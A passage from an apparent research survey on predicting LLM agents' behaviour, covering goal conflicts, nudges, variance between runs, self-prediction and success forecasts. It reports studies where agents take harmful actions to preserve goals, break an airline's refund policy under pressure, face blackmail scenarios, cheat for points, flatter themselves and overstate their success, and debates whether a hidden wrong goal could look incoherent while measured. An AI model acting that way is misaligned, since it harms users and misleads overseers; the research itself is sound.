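Jaipersaud and Creager also presented 94 of the conflicts in fictional stories, which made the model much more likely to refuse. On the fitted line, a conflict that was evenly balanced as a short question had odds of about 1,900 to 1 in favour of refusal as a story. The ranking of the conflicts changed less, with a correlation of 0.69 between the two versions. An observer could use the short questions to judge roughly which conflicts are riskiest, but not how often the model will do harm.

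Changing the form of the answer had the opposite effect. With the same stories, the average probability of harm was 37.5% when the model chose between two labels, 47.8% when it described its next action in a sentence and 73.8% when it made a tool call. The goals and harms were identical, so a utility function over outcomes does not explain the difference.

Finally, they turned the stories into tasks in which the model works through a mailbox over several steps. They divided the rate of harmful action into two parts:

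$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{resolves the conflict}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{resolves it}).$$

| What the model has to find out | Harmful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the prompt states that only the harmful act would preserve the goal | 45.3% |
| Which act would preserve the goal | 25.4% |
| The facts in the mailbox, then which act would preserve the goal | 2.8% |

The 2.8% rate of harmful acts is low mostly because 84% of these runs ended with neither the harmful act nor a refusal. Among the runs that did resolve the conflict, roughly one in six was harmful.

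The distinction matters for predicting how a better agent would behave. A better search tool should make little difference if a model refuses in order to avoid harm, but it could raise the rate of harm considerably if the model never finds the relevant emails. The coding agent that repaired only nearby bugs posed the same problem, since its limited search looked like a preference.

### Defaults, suggestions and recommendations

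A nudge is a change in how options appear that influences a choice without removing any option or greatly changing its costs. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tests several nudges in a game that people have also played. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes but has to spend points to see what each basket contains. In some rounds, the game offers one basket as the default.

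Without the nudge, people chose the basket that would have been the default 51% of the time. With the nudge, they chose it 88% of the time, and GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku almost always did. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a rational agent may well accept a good default when information is costly. The default was the basket with the most prizes in total, and these three models earned about 180 points with the nudge, compared with 148 to 163 without it.

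Suggestions provide better evidence of harm. When the game recommended a basket at the start, people chose it 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. The suggestion hardly changed people's earnings. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o had earned about as much as people, at about 171 points, but with an early suggestion no model averaged more than 159.

The game also highlighted one type of prize by making it cheaper to inspect. A rational agent should respond to a lower price, but the models were more likely than people to start with the cheaper cells when that was a poor choice. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove their sensitivity to nudges. These models are now several generations old.

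*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models in a simulated online grocery shop. The agents used a web browser to choose between two products in each of six categories, making 21,600 choices. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so agents that ignored the nudge would choose the promoted one half the time.

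| Nudge | Odds ratio | Promoted product chosen, no reasoning | Promoted product chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop selects one product in advance | 8.7 | 92% | 86% |
| The shop says one product has the highest customer satisfaction | 37.2 | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping the preselected product but multiplied the odds of choosing the recommended one by 1.7. Halimeh and colleagues interpret this using a theory of human thinking in which deliberation weakens automatic responses and strengthens responses to information that requires thought.

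A goal-based model offers a simpler explanation. The user had expressed no preference between the products, so customer satisfaction was relevant information, while the shop's preselection was weak evidence of quality. An agent that reasons more should give more weight to the satisfaction claim and less to the preselection. This prediction fits some LLMs much better than others. High reasoning reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, as expected if it ignored the preselection, but the average across all six models was still 86%.

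When an agent follows a cue nearly every time, the choice rate can't show how strong the cue is. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) therefore raised the price of the product the cue promoted until the agent chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials with seven models. At equal prices, six of the cue conditions each won at least 95% of choices, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

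Some cues carry information that could sensibly lead a rational agent to pay more, such as a claim that more than 10,000 customers chose the product, but others carry none. In one test, one product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it. The two sentences state the same fact, but the positive wording was worth one of the largest premiums, which no utility function over the products themselves can explain.

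An observer could add a bonus for the wording to the agent's utility function and use the function to predict choices at other prices. But Buecheler and colleagues warn that the bonus depends on the prompt, the products, their order and the sampling settings, so they don't treat it as a fixed preference. The observer would have to measure it again for a different shop.

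## Repeated runs of the same task

An agent can behave differently from one run to the next even when its prompt, tools and situation stay the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran each of their coding agents ten times on every issue in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with unit tests that check the agent's repair. They tested three open-weight models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

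An agent's overall success rate was fairly stable across its ten runs through the benchmark, with the best and worst runs differing by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results on individual issues varied much more, as the table shows for two agents at their usual temperatures.

| Model and scaffold | Solved in an average run | Solved at least once in five runs | Solved in all five runs | Mixed results in five runs |
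|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

With the temperature set to 0, which should make every run identical, success rates still varied at least as much as before. Rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which token scores highest. Every later token then depends on the changed one.

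In one case at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about how to add a method to a piece of code. The reasoning in one run then turned to searching for the relevant class, and in the other to checking the source code. The first run searched a single file and later put the new method in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the issue. An observer could well be right that both runs had the goal of solving the issue, but could not use that goal to predict which run would fail.

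### Bias and variance in an agent's errors

Statisticians divide error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs. Suppose an agent has to add up some timesheets, and the correct total is 100 hours. If it reports $x_i$ in run $i$ and its average report is $\bar x$, then over ten runs

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{10}\sum_i (x_i-100)^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(\bar x-100)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{10}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

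The table applies this to three possible agents.

| Agent | Totals reported in ten runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 every time | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90 five times, 110 five times | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 100 nine times, 110 once | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

Agents A and B have the same error, but only A's mistakes look as though they might serve a goal, such as overcharging a client. A may also just be misreading the same column every time.

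*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) calls the last column error-incoherence. For a pass-or-fail unit test, it equals the agent's pass rate. An agent that passes nine times in ten has an error of 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. Over many tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that an agent that failed a test in one run would pass it in another.

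### Longer runs and larger models

Hägele and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, studied whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. In the summer of 2025, they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which are several generations behind the models of late 2026. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench. For most tasks, the researchers collected at least 30 samples per question.

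Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer, and on software issues where they took more actions. Harder tasks usually take longer, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task. They split the runs at the median length and found that variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half, although both halves had similar success rates. On SWE-bench, this suggests that failures in the longer runs were spread over more tests instead of recurring in the same ones.

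*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A long argument could justify several answers to a question, while a short one may justify only one or two. The extra variance would then come from the question, not the model. Someone predicting the model's answer would face the same uncertainty either way, but couldn't assume that longer reasoning would make the model less consistent. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, variance fell slightly as a share of error for every model except Sonnet 4.

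Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew, variance's share of their error fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the results were very noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models got larger, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The largest model had only about 5 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about agents in practical use.

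### Inconsistent errors and the absence of a goal

*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks will probably not reflect the pursuit of any stable goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post by the forum writer RobertM, disputes this. An AI with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent, as agent C does, even if it nearly always achieved its goal, and a model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

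Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that the measure describes what errors consist of, not how common they are or how consistent the successful runs are. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that a system secretly pursuing the wrong goal would show up as bias, since it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. RobertM had already told another commenter that such a system could look incoherent but friendly while researchers were measuring it. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their blog post and now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

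A goal can even require variation between runs. One commenter on RobertM's post points out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, so a perfect player would make different moves each time.

A member of the research team suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and noted that the paper didn't study whether errors within a single run are correlated. That correlation matters a great deal for goal attribution. Suppose a coding agent has to deal with several bugs in each run, and across many runs it repairs the cause of any given bug 70% of the time and hides the symptom 30% of the time. There are at least two ways this could happen:

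- The agent chooses separately for each bug, with a 70% chance of repairing it.
- In 70% of runs the agent repairs every bug, and in the other 30% it hides every symptom.

Both agents have the same variance on every bug, and therefore the same error-incoherence. But if an agent hides the first symptom in a new run, the chance that it will hide the next one is 30% for the first agent and 100% for the second. Within each run, the second agent behaves as if it had a stable goal, and comparing runs one bug at a time would not reveal this.

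Inconsistent failures can also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that loses track of important information during a long run, one that never looks for it, and one that has it but weighs it wrongly. Only the last has a problem with its values. The author proposes a test that repeats the important information just before the decision. If the agent then acts correctly, it had probably lost track of that information. The author expects such losses to explain most of the inconsistency in long runs but hasn't run the test.

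### Different routes to the same outcome

Two runs can differ in the agent's actions, the result, or both. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the consistency of actions and results separately. For actions, it compares how often the agent uses each type and in what order. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) counts a run as successful if it leaves the system in the right final state, such as a confirmed reservation for the right passenger, whatever actions the agent took.

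Suppose the booking agent chooses the same flight in ten runs but uses seven different sequences of tool calls. Its next tool call is hard to predict, but we can predict its choice in all ten runs by assuming its goal is to book that kind of flight. The variation also strengthens the case for a goal, because a fixed routine could explain ten identical runs but not seven different sequences that end in the same choice. The variation supports a goal only if the agent could have chosen another flight. If the search tool returned a single flight, the agent would choose it whatever its goal.

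Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, looked at which parts of a route vary. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, did 19 office tasks ten times each, which gave 1,140 recorded runs. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation started with the models. Yagubyan used two measures:

- **Tool sequence similarity** is 1 minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. If one run searches, checks the baggage rules and books, and another searches and books, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.
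- **Argument consistency** is the share of distinct inputs that two calls have in common. If two searches both specify Lisbon and Friday, but one asks for arrival before 12:00 and the other before 11:59, they share two of four distinct inputs and score 0.5.

The averages were 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. The models' final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases, even when the tool sequences were identical. An observer could therefore expect to predict an agent's choice of tool more accurately than the exact call it will make.

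When a model's tool sequences on a task had a similarity of at least 0.90 across runs, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a run that skipped a required tool counted as incorrect and also lowered the similarity. The consistency of tool arguments had no detectable relationship with correctness, so many of the differences in arguments were probably harmless. Vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, produced less consistent sequences and arguments than clear ones.

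This result suggests that not all variation in how an agent does a task should be treated as flexible pursuit of one goal. An agent that changes its search terms between runs may well reach the same outcome, but one that uses different tools in each run is more likely to fail in some of them.

### Disagreement between runs as a sign of failure

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents that search for documents to answer questions. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each of 200 questions ten times. When a model used at most two different action sequences for a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time. When it used four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time.

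Mehta then tested whether disagreement between runs could identify the questions a model would get wrong. The test used three of the models and 100 questions, with five runs per question. Disagreement had a concordance index of 0.65 to 0.74, while the models' stated confidence after each run scored 0.48 to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding stated confidence to disagreement didn't improve the results.

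Much of this pattern reflects the difficulty of the questions. Once Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between the number of sequences and accuracy weakened for three models and disappeared for Claude. Disagreement between runs can still be a warning, since it shows that a question is hard for the model even when nobody knows the answer.

Where runs first diverged was much less informative. Agreement on the second action was a poor predictor of whether the majority answer would be right (concordance index 0.49 to 0.60). Runs can therefore split early and still reach the same answer.

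Agents can also behave consistently when they are wrong. Of the questions on which Claude's most common answer was wrong, 61% had at most two distinct action sequences, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. This limits how much repeated runs can improve accuracy, and taking the majority answer of three runs raised it by at most 2 percentage points. An agent that makes the same mistake every time is unreliable but easy to predict, at least for an observer who has seen earlier runs. Its consistency doesn't show a preference for the wrong answer, because a gap in its knowledge could also produce the same mistake each time.

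### How variance sets a noise ceiling

Suppose an agent takes an action with probability $p$ each time it faces the same situation, and an observer predicts it with probability $q$. The observer's expected Brier score is

$$\mathbb{E}[(q-y)^2] = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term is the observer's error. The second term is 0 when the agent always does the same thing and 0.25 when it is equally likely to act or not. The average of the second term over all the test cases is the noise ceiling for any predictor with the same information.

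Repeated runs provide an estimate of this limit without a model of the agent's goals. Two runs of the same task give different results with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the limit is half the rate at which results differ. If an agent does each of 200 tasks twice and the results differ on 60, that rate is 30% and the best possible Brier score is about 0.15.

The share of mixed results in Bjarnason and colleagues' study gives a rough limit on how accurately one can predict whether an agent will solve an issue. If an agent solves an issue with probability $p$ on each run, five runs give mixed results with probability $5v(1-v)$, where $v = p(1-p)$. Because $v$ is never above 0.25, this probability lies between $3.75v$ and $5v$. The average $v$ therefore lies between the share of mixed results divided by 5 and that share divided by 3.75.

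| Agent | Best possible Brier score | Brier score from always predicting the average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 0.075 to 0.100 | 0.226 |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 0.054 to 0.072 | 0.232 |

A predictor that scored 0.12 for DeepSWE-preview would achieve between 70% and 84% of the possible improvement over the average rate, although its score would look far from perfect. Without the repeated runs, a researcher might blame the remaining error on a wrongly inferred goal and keep adding preferences to explain noise.

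Predicting an agent's whole sequence of actions is much harder than predicting the outcome. If an agent has an 80% chance of taking the most likely action at each of 20 independent steps, even a perfect model of the agent would predict the exact sequence only about 1% of the time ($0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$). The agent might still reach the same outcome in every run.

The limit also depends on what the observer knows. A forecast made before a run has to cover every way the run might go, whereas a forecast of the next action can use everything the agent has done so far. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, knowing a run's reasoning removed about half the variance in its stated probabilities. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes measuring consistency between runs with identical histories, which suits forecasts of the next action.

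### Answering variance with wider probabilities

A calibrated observer makes less extreme predictions when an agent's behaviour varies between runs. If an agent repairs the cause of a bug in 70% of runs, the right forecast for a new run is 70%, even if the observer is certain that the agent prefers repairing. Predicting 95% because repairing is the agent's goal would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.27.

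The forecast should also allow for how few runs the observer has seen. A simple method is to treat every value of $p$ as equally plausible before the first run. After seeing an action in $c$ of $n$ runs, the observer then predicts it in the next run with probability $(c+1)/(n+2)$. This gives 80% for a repair seen in three of three runs, and 92% for one seen in ten of ten.

Making every forecast less extreme by the same amount is a poor substitute for estimating how much the outcome of each task varies. Suppose an agent always succeeds at one task and succeeds half the time at another. Predicting 75% for both is calibrated on average but gives an expected Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.125 for predicting 100% and 50%. Fitting a single β to all of an agent's behaviour can cause a similar problem, because the agent may be much noisier on some tasks than the differences in value would suggest.

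The observer should also update during a run if actions within it are correlated. For the agent that either repairs every bug or hides every symptom, the forecast should start at 70% and move to nearly 0% or 100% once the observer sees how the agent handles the first bug. If the agent chooses separately for each bug, the forecast should stay at 70% throughout.

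## Comparisons with predictors that infer no goal

A rational-agent model is worth building only if it predicts an agent better than simpler methods do. An observer could, for example, ask the agent what it would do, or assume that it will behave like other models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared fifteen such methods on nine behavioural evaluations. They tested six small and mid-sized models, and ran Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve model entries.

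### Asking the model, or watching other models

Each evaluation consists of several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one. Other evaluations cover factual knowledge, demographic bias, cheating for points, lying under pressure and misusing tools. A method predicts the rate in every condition, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, averaged over models and evaluations.

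Blandfort and Pawar chose the settings for each method on one part of the data, wrote down what they expected, and then scored every method once on a frozen test set. The table shows the main results.

| What the prediction is based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | +0.16 |
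| The model's answer about itself, given its own record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Another model's answer, given the same record | +0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test items | +0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

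More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. Replacing "you" with "AI agents in general" made no clear difference, since the gap between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be chance. A model's answers about itself also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (+0.25 and +0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models draw on a general picture of how AI assistants behave.

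The word "you" made the answers more flattering. Where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. In the tool-misuse evaluation, every model answered that it would never misuse a tool.

Computing the average behind the +0.53 requires running other models in the conditions being forecast, so the average can't predict behaviour in a situation that nobody has tried. An inverse planner would instead use the agent's own past actions. Its closest comparison in the table is therefore the other model that reads the agent's record (+0.28, or +0.30 with the record set out as one block of text).

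None of the fifteen methods is an inverse planner. The closest, which scored +0.09, uses a model's own statements about how often it would put one value before another, but has no planner to work out what those values imply for the model's actions. The study therefore provides a baseline for rational-agent models but does not test one. The success of the average does not show that goals are irrelevant, since models with similar training may well share goals.

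### Where other models are a poor guide

The average of other models predicted behaviour very well for cheating (a correlation of +0.89) and factual knowledge (+0.83), where the same conditions are tempting or difficult for nearly every model. It failed to predict whether agents obey a company's policy (−0.09).

In that evaluation, the model works as an airline's customer service agent. It has a policy of about 1,300 words and tools that change records in a simulated database. A simulated customer asks for something the policy forbids and keeps pushing. The software doesn't block forbidden changes, so whether they happen depends on the agent.

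In a hypothetical example of how goals could matter, two agents decide whether to grant airline refunds that the policy forbids. Agent A's goal is to help customers in distress, and agent B's is to limit the airline's losses.

| Request | Agent A grants it | Agent B grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Bereaved customer, large refund | 80% | 10% |
| Bereaved customer, small refund | 80% | 80% |
| Impatient customer, large refund | 10% | 10% |
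| Impatient customer, small refund | 10% | 80% |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, so B's behaviour does not help predict A's. But an observer who had inferred A's goal from earlier requests could predict all four of A's rates.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of predictable variation that is specific to each model as $1-(r/c)^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share is about 0.04 for factual knowledge and 0.97 for the airline policy. If a rational-agent model can improve on the average, it has the most room to do so in evaluations like the airline policy one.

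The evidence for this is weak. The test set had only seven airline conditions, and the correlation was −0.09 there but +0.32 on the data used to choose settings. Even at +0.32 the formula would give a share of roughly 80% to 90%, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the test result, which looks unlucky. But variation specific to a model could come from quirks in how it reads particular requests rather than from a goal. The other model that read each agent's record scored −0.12 here, and no method scored above +0.24, so nobody has yet found a pattern that carries over to new requests.

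An inverse planner would also have to compete with simulation. In one of the fifteen methods, an LLM writes scenarios that resemble the real ones, and the researchers count what the agent does in them. This method scored only +0.14 overall, but it scored +0.56 on Anthropic's scenarios about blackmail and other harmful acts, where the average of other models scored +0.30. Showing the scenario writer the real scenarios lowered the score to +0.27. The scenarios it then wrote kept the email inbox format but mostly lost the pressure that had led models to misbehave.

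### Forecasting whether an agent will succeed

Developers often want to predict only whether an agent will complete its task, which is simpler than predicting what it will do. The easiest way to forecast this is again to ask a model. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of the same model then inspected the finished work and estimated the probability that it was correct.

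| Model | Average stated probability | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models' estimates barely separated good work from bad, with concordance indices of 0.51 to 0.58. Estimates made before any work began did slightly better (0.53 to 0.64), though the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. Watching the work in progress didn't help much either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% at one quarter of the run to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. The models tested are now about a year old.

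Kaddour and colleagues tried to improve such forecasts by telling the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving a probability. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used the probability that the model had assigned to each token it produced, rather than what the agent said about its chances. They summarised each run in 48 numbers, such as measures of how confidence changed from step to step, and fitted a logistic regression to runs with known outcomes.

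Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent itself to forecast whether it would succeed. A small Qwen model did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and at every step stated the probability that the run would succeed. Its reward included 1 minus the Brier score of that forecast, so the agent did best by stating its true chance of success.

The next table gives the calibration error before and after each change. To calculate this error, researchers group forecasts with similar probabilities, compare each group's average forecast with its success rate, and average the differences. The last column gives the concordance index.

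| Change | Task | Calibration error | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for bugs first (GPT-5.2-Codex) | Software | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Look for bugs first (Claude Opus 4.5) | Software | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| Use the whole run instead of stated confidence | Simple factual questions | 0.121 → 0.068 | 0.66 → 0.75 |
| Use the whole run instead of stated confidence | Graduate-level science | 0.454 → 0.102 | 0.59 → 0.71 |
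| Use the whole run instead of stated confidence | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 → 0.031 | 0.61 → 0.64 |
| Train on outcomes | ALFWorld | 0.42 → 0.05–0.12 | 0.69 → 0.74–0.79 (first three steps) |

Calibration improved much more than ranking did. Lowering every estimate can remove most of an overconfident forecaster's calibration error without making it any better at identifying which runs will fail. The search for bugs did this for GPT-5.2-Codex, lowering the estimates by about the same amount for good and bad work. A standard statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01.

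Much of the gain in ALFWorld also came from moving the average forecast closer to the base rate. Failed runs lasted longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to runs that succeeded. The untrained agent's average forecast was 47.5%, and training lowered it to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have a Brier score of $0.057 \times 0.943 \approx 0.054$, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054.

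Hathidara then separated two skills that the overall ranking combines: telling easy tasks from hard ones, and telling good attempts from bad attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, training improved only the first. The untrained agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of each of 64 tasks, whereas the trained agents could already rank the tasks somewhat. In a second simulation, TextWorld, training also helped the agent tell good attempts from bad ones during the first three steps. Telling attempts apart is the useful skill for an observer who wants to know how a particular run will go.

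### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

Multiplying an agent's chances of getting each step right can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds, even when the forecast for each step is perfectly calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a two-step run in which a single coin toss decides both steps. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a 50% forecast for each is calibrated. The product is 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the same forecasts are still calibrated, but the run never succeeds.

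The correct calculation uses the chance of each step given that the earlier ones went well:

$$P(\text{all } T \text{ steps succeed}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{all earlier steps succeeded}).$$

The same arithmetic applies to forecasts of actions. For the coding agent that repairs every bug in 70% of runs and hides every symptom in the rest, a 70% forecast of repair for each bug is calibrated. But multiplying these forecasts over ten bugs gives a 3% chance that the agent repairs them all, when the true figure is 70%.

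Lin and colleagues measured how strongly steps depend on each other in ALFWorld, where a built-in planner can check whether a step took the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no such mistake. The actual share was 62%, so ignoring the dependence made this forecast too pessimistic.

Agents' own forecasts have a different problem, which is that their errors change during the run. Qwen3.5-9B understated its chance of completing the task by 12 percentage points over the first ten steps, then overstated it by 42 points over the last ten of the 50 steps allowed. Its confidence in individual steps was too low throughout. Averaging over the whole run hides the late overconfidence, which occurs when someone deciding whether to intervene most needs a good forecast.

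A baseline that used only the number of steps so far did far better than this agent's forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.168 against 0.300. Runs that are going well tend to finish early, so a run still unfinished at step 40 is probably going badly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the agent's forecasts ranked runs worse than chance, with a concordance index of 0.29. Recalibrating them brought the calibration error almost to zero, but only by making them nearly constant.

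Stronger models may do better. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions with a search tool, its forecasts ranked runs better than the step count did. However, these runs averaged fewer than three steps, so the step count provided little information for ranking them. The forecasts were still overconfident at every step.

### What a success forecast leaves out

A forecast of success isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. If a coding agent completes 35% of its tasks, the other 65% of runs could end with an honest but faulty repair, a request for help, or rewritten tests. These outcomes have very different consequences, but the forecast doesn't distinguish between them.

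An agent's goal also does not determine whether it succeeds. In ALFWorld runs where Qwen3.5-9B made a step that took it further from its goal, it later recovered the lost ground about 60% of the time. But it completed the task in only about 10% of those runs, because the recovery used up too much of its budget. An observer could correctly infer the agent's goal and predict that it would try to get back on course, and still be wrong about the outcome. To forecast the outcome, a rational-agent model also needs an estimate of the agent's abilities, like the one used in Everitt and colleagues' block-building experiments.

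A model can also use the actions in a run to predict success without inferring what the agent wants. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses a fixed text encoder to turn each action and observation into a list of numbers, then trains a model to separate successful from failed attempts at the same task. Such a method could forecast success better than an inverse planner yet give no information about how the agent would behave with different tools.

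### Predicting the next tool call

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate While You Reason*, predicted actions directly so that software could run an agent's next tool call before the agent asks for it. Agents spend a lot of time waiting for tools, and this could save some of it, but only if the prediction has the right tool and exactly the right inputs.

The comparison used predictors for an agent built on Qwen3-4B. Each predictor was given the run so far and had to name the agent's next call immediately, while the agent could reason first.

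| Predictor | Exact calls predicted, search questions | Exact calls predicted, airline service |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, the agent's own model | 25.3% | 37.2% |

The agent's own model was the best predictor, and the same was true for an agent built on Qwen3.5-4B. The other predictors were smaller and weaker, so this result may reflect ability more than self-knowledge. It therefore may not contradict Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models have little knowledge specific to themselves, although it seems to. A model of similar or greater strength from another developer would be a fairer comparison.

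The two studies also test different abilities. To predict its next call, a model can start from the same text as the agent and do much of the same processing. Predicting how often it would break a rule across many conversations requires information about its behaviour in conversations it hasn't been shown, so a model could do this poorly even if it predicts its next call well.

Ji and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict its own later calls, first by fine-tuning it on examples and then by using reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions. Its average prediction score over five sets of tasks rose from 29.1% to 44.1% after fine-tuning and to 61.2% after reinforcement learning, while its success at the tasks stayed about the same. Some of this gain may have come from the agent becoming more predictable, since the same weights produce both the predictions and the calls. Blandfort and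 Pawar found a related problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they used to behave.

These figures are a demanding and perhaps unsuitable baseline for a rational-agent model. If the agent's goal is to find a flight, such a model could predict a flight search, but the goal gives it no basis for predicting the wording. It would be fairer to compare the methods on the agent's choice of tool, or on choices with consequences, such as which flight it books. The comparison should also score predicted probabilities, because a count of exact matches can't show whether a predictor was less confident when it was more likely to be wrong.

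### How people generalise from what they see

Human predictions are another natural baseline, since people often decide what to delegate to an agent after watching it a few times. Jha and colleagues showed people three complete runs of a character in a grid world and the start of a fourth, then asked them to predict its next five moves. Other people had controlled the characters in one experiment, and the characters followed scripts in another. Neither experiment can show how well people would predict an LLM agent, whose habits may be much less familiar.

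*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studies how people generalise from an LLM's answer to one question to its likely performance on another. These generalisations are regular enough for a statistical model to predict, but they can be wrong. When mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models sometimes do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people trust them with questions they can't reliably answer. For instance, someone who sees a model solve a hard physics problem might stop checking its simple arithmetic.

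The same thing could happen with goals. A user who watches an agent refuse to overcharge one customer may conclude that it cares about honesty and let it manage the accounts unsupervised. One such refusal might be fair evidence of a person's character, but an LLM agent's refusal might depend on the wording of that customer's message. The 2024 study covers only inferences from a single question, and it notes that people's expectations may change as they learn more about what LLMs can do.
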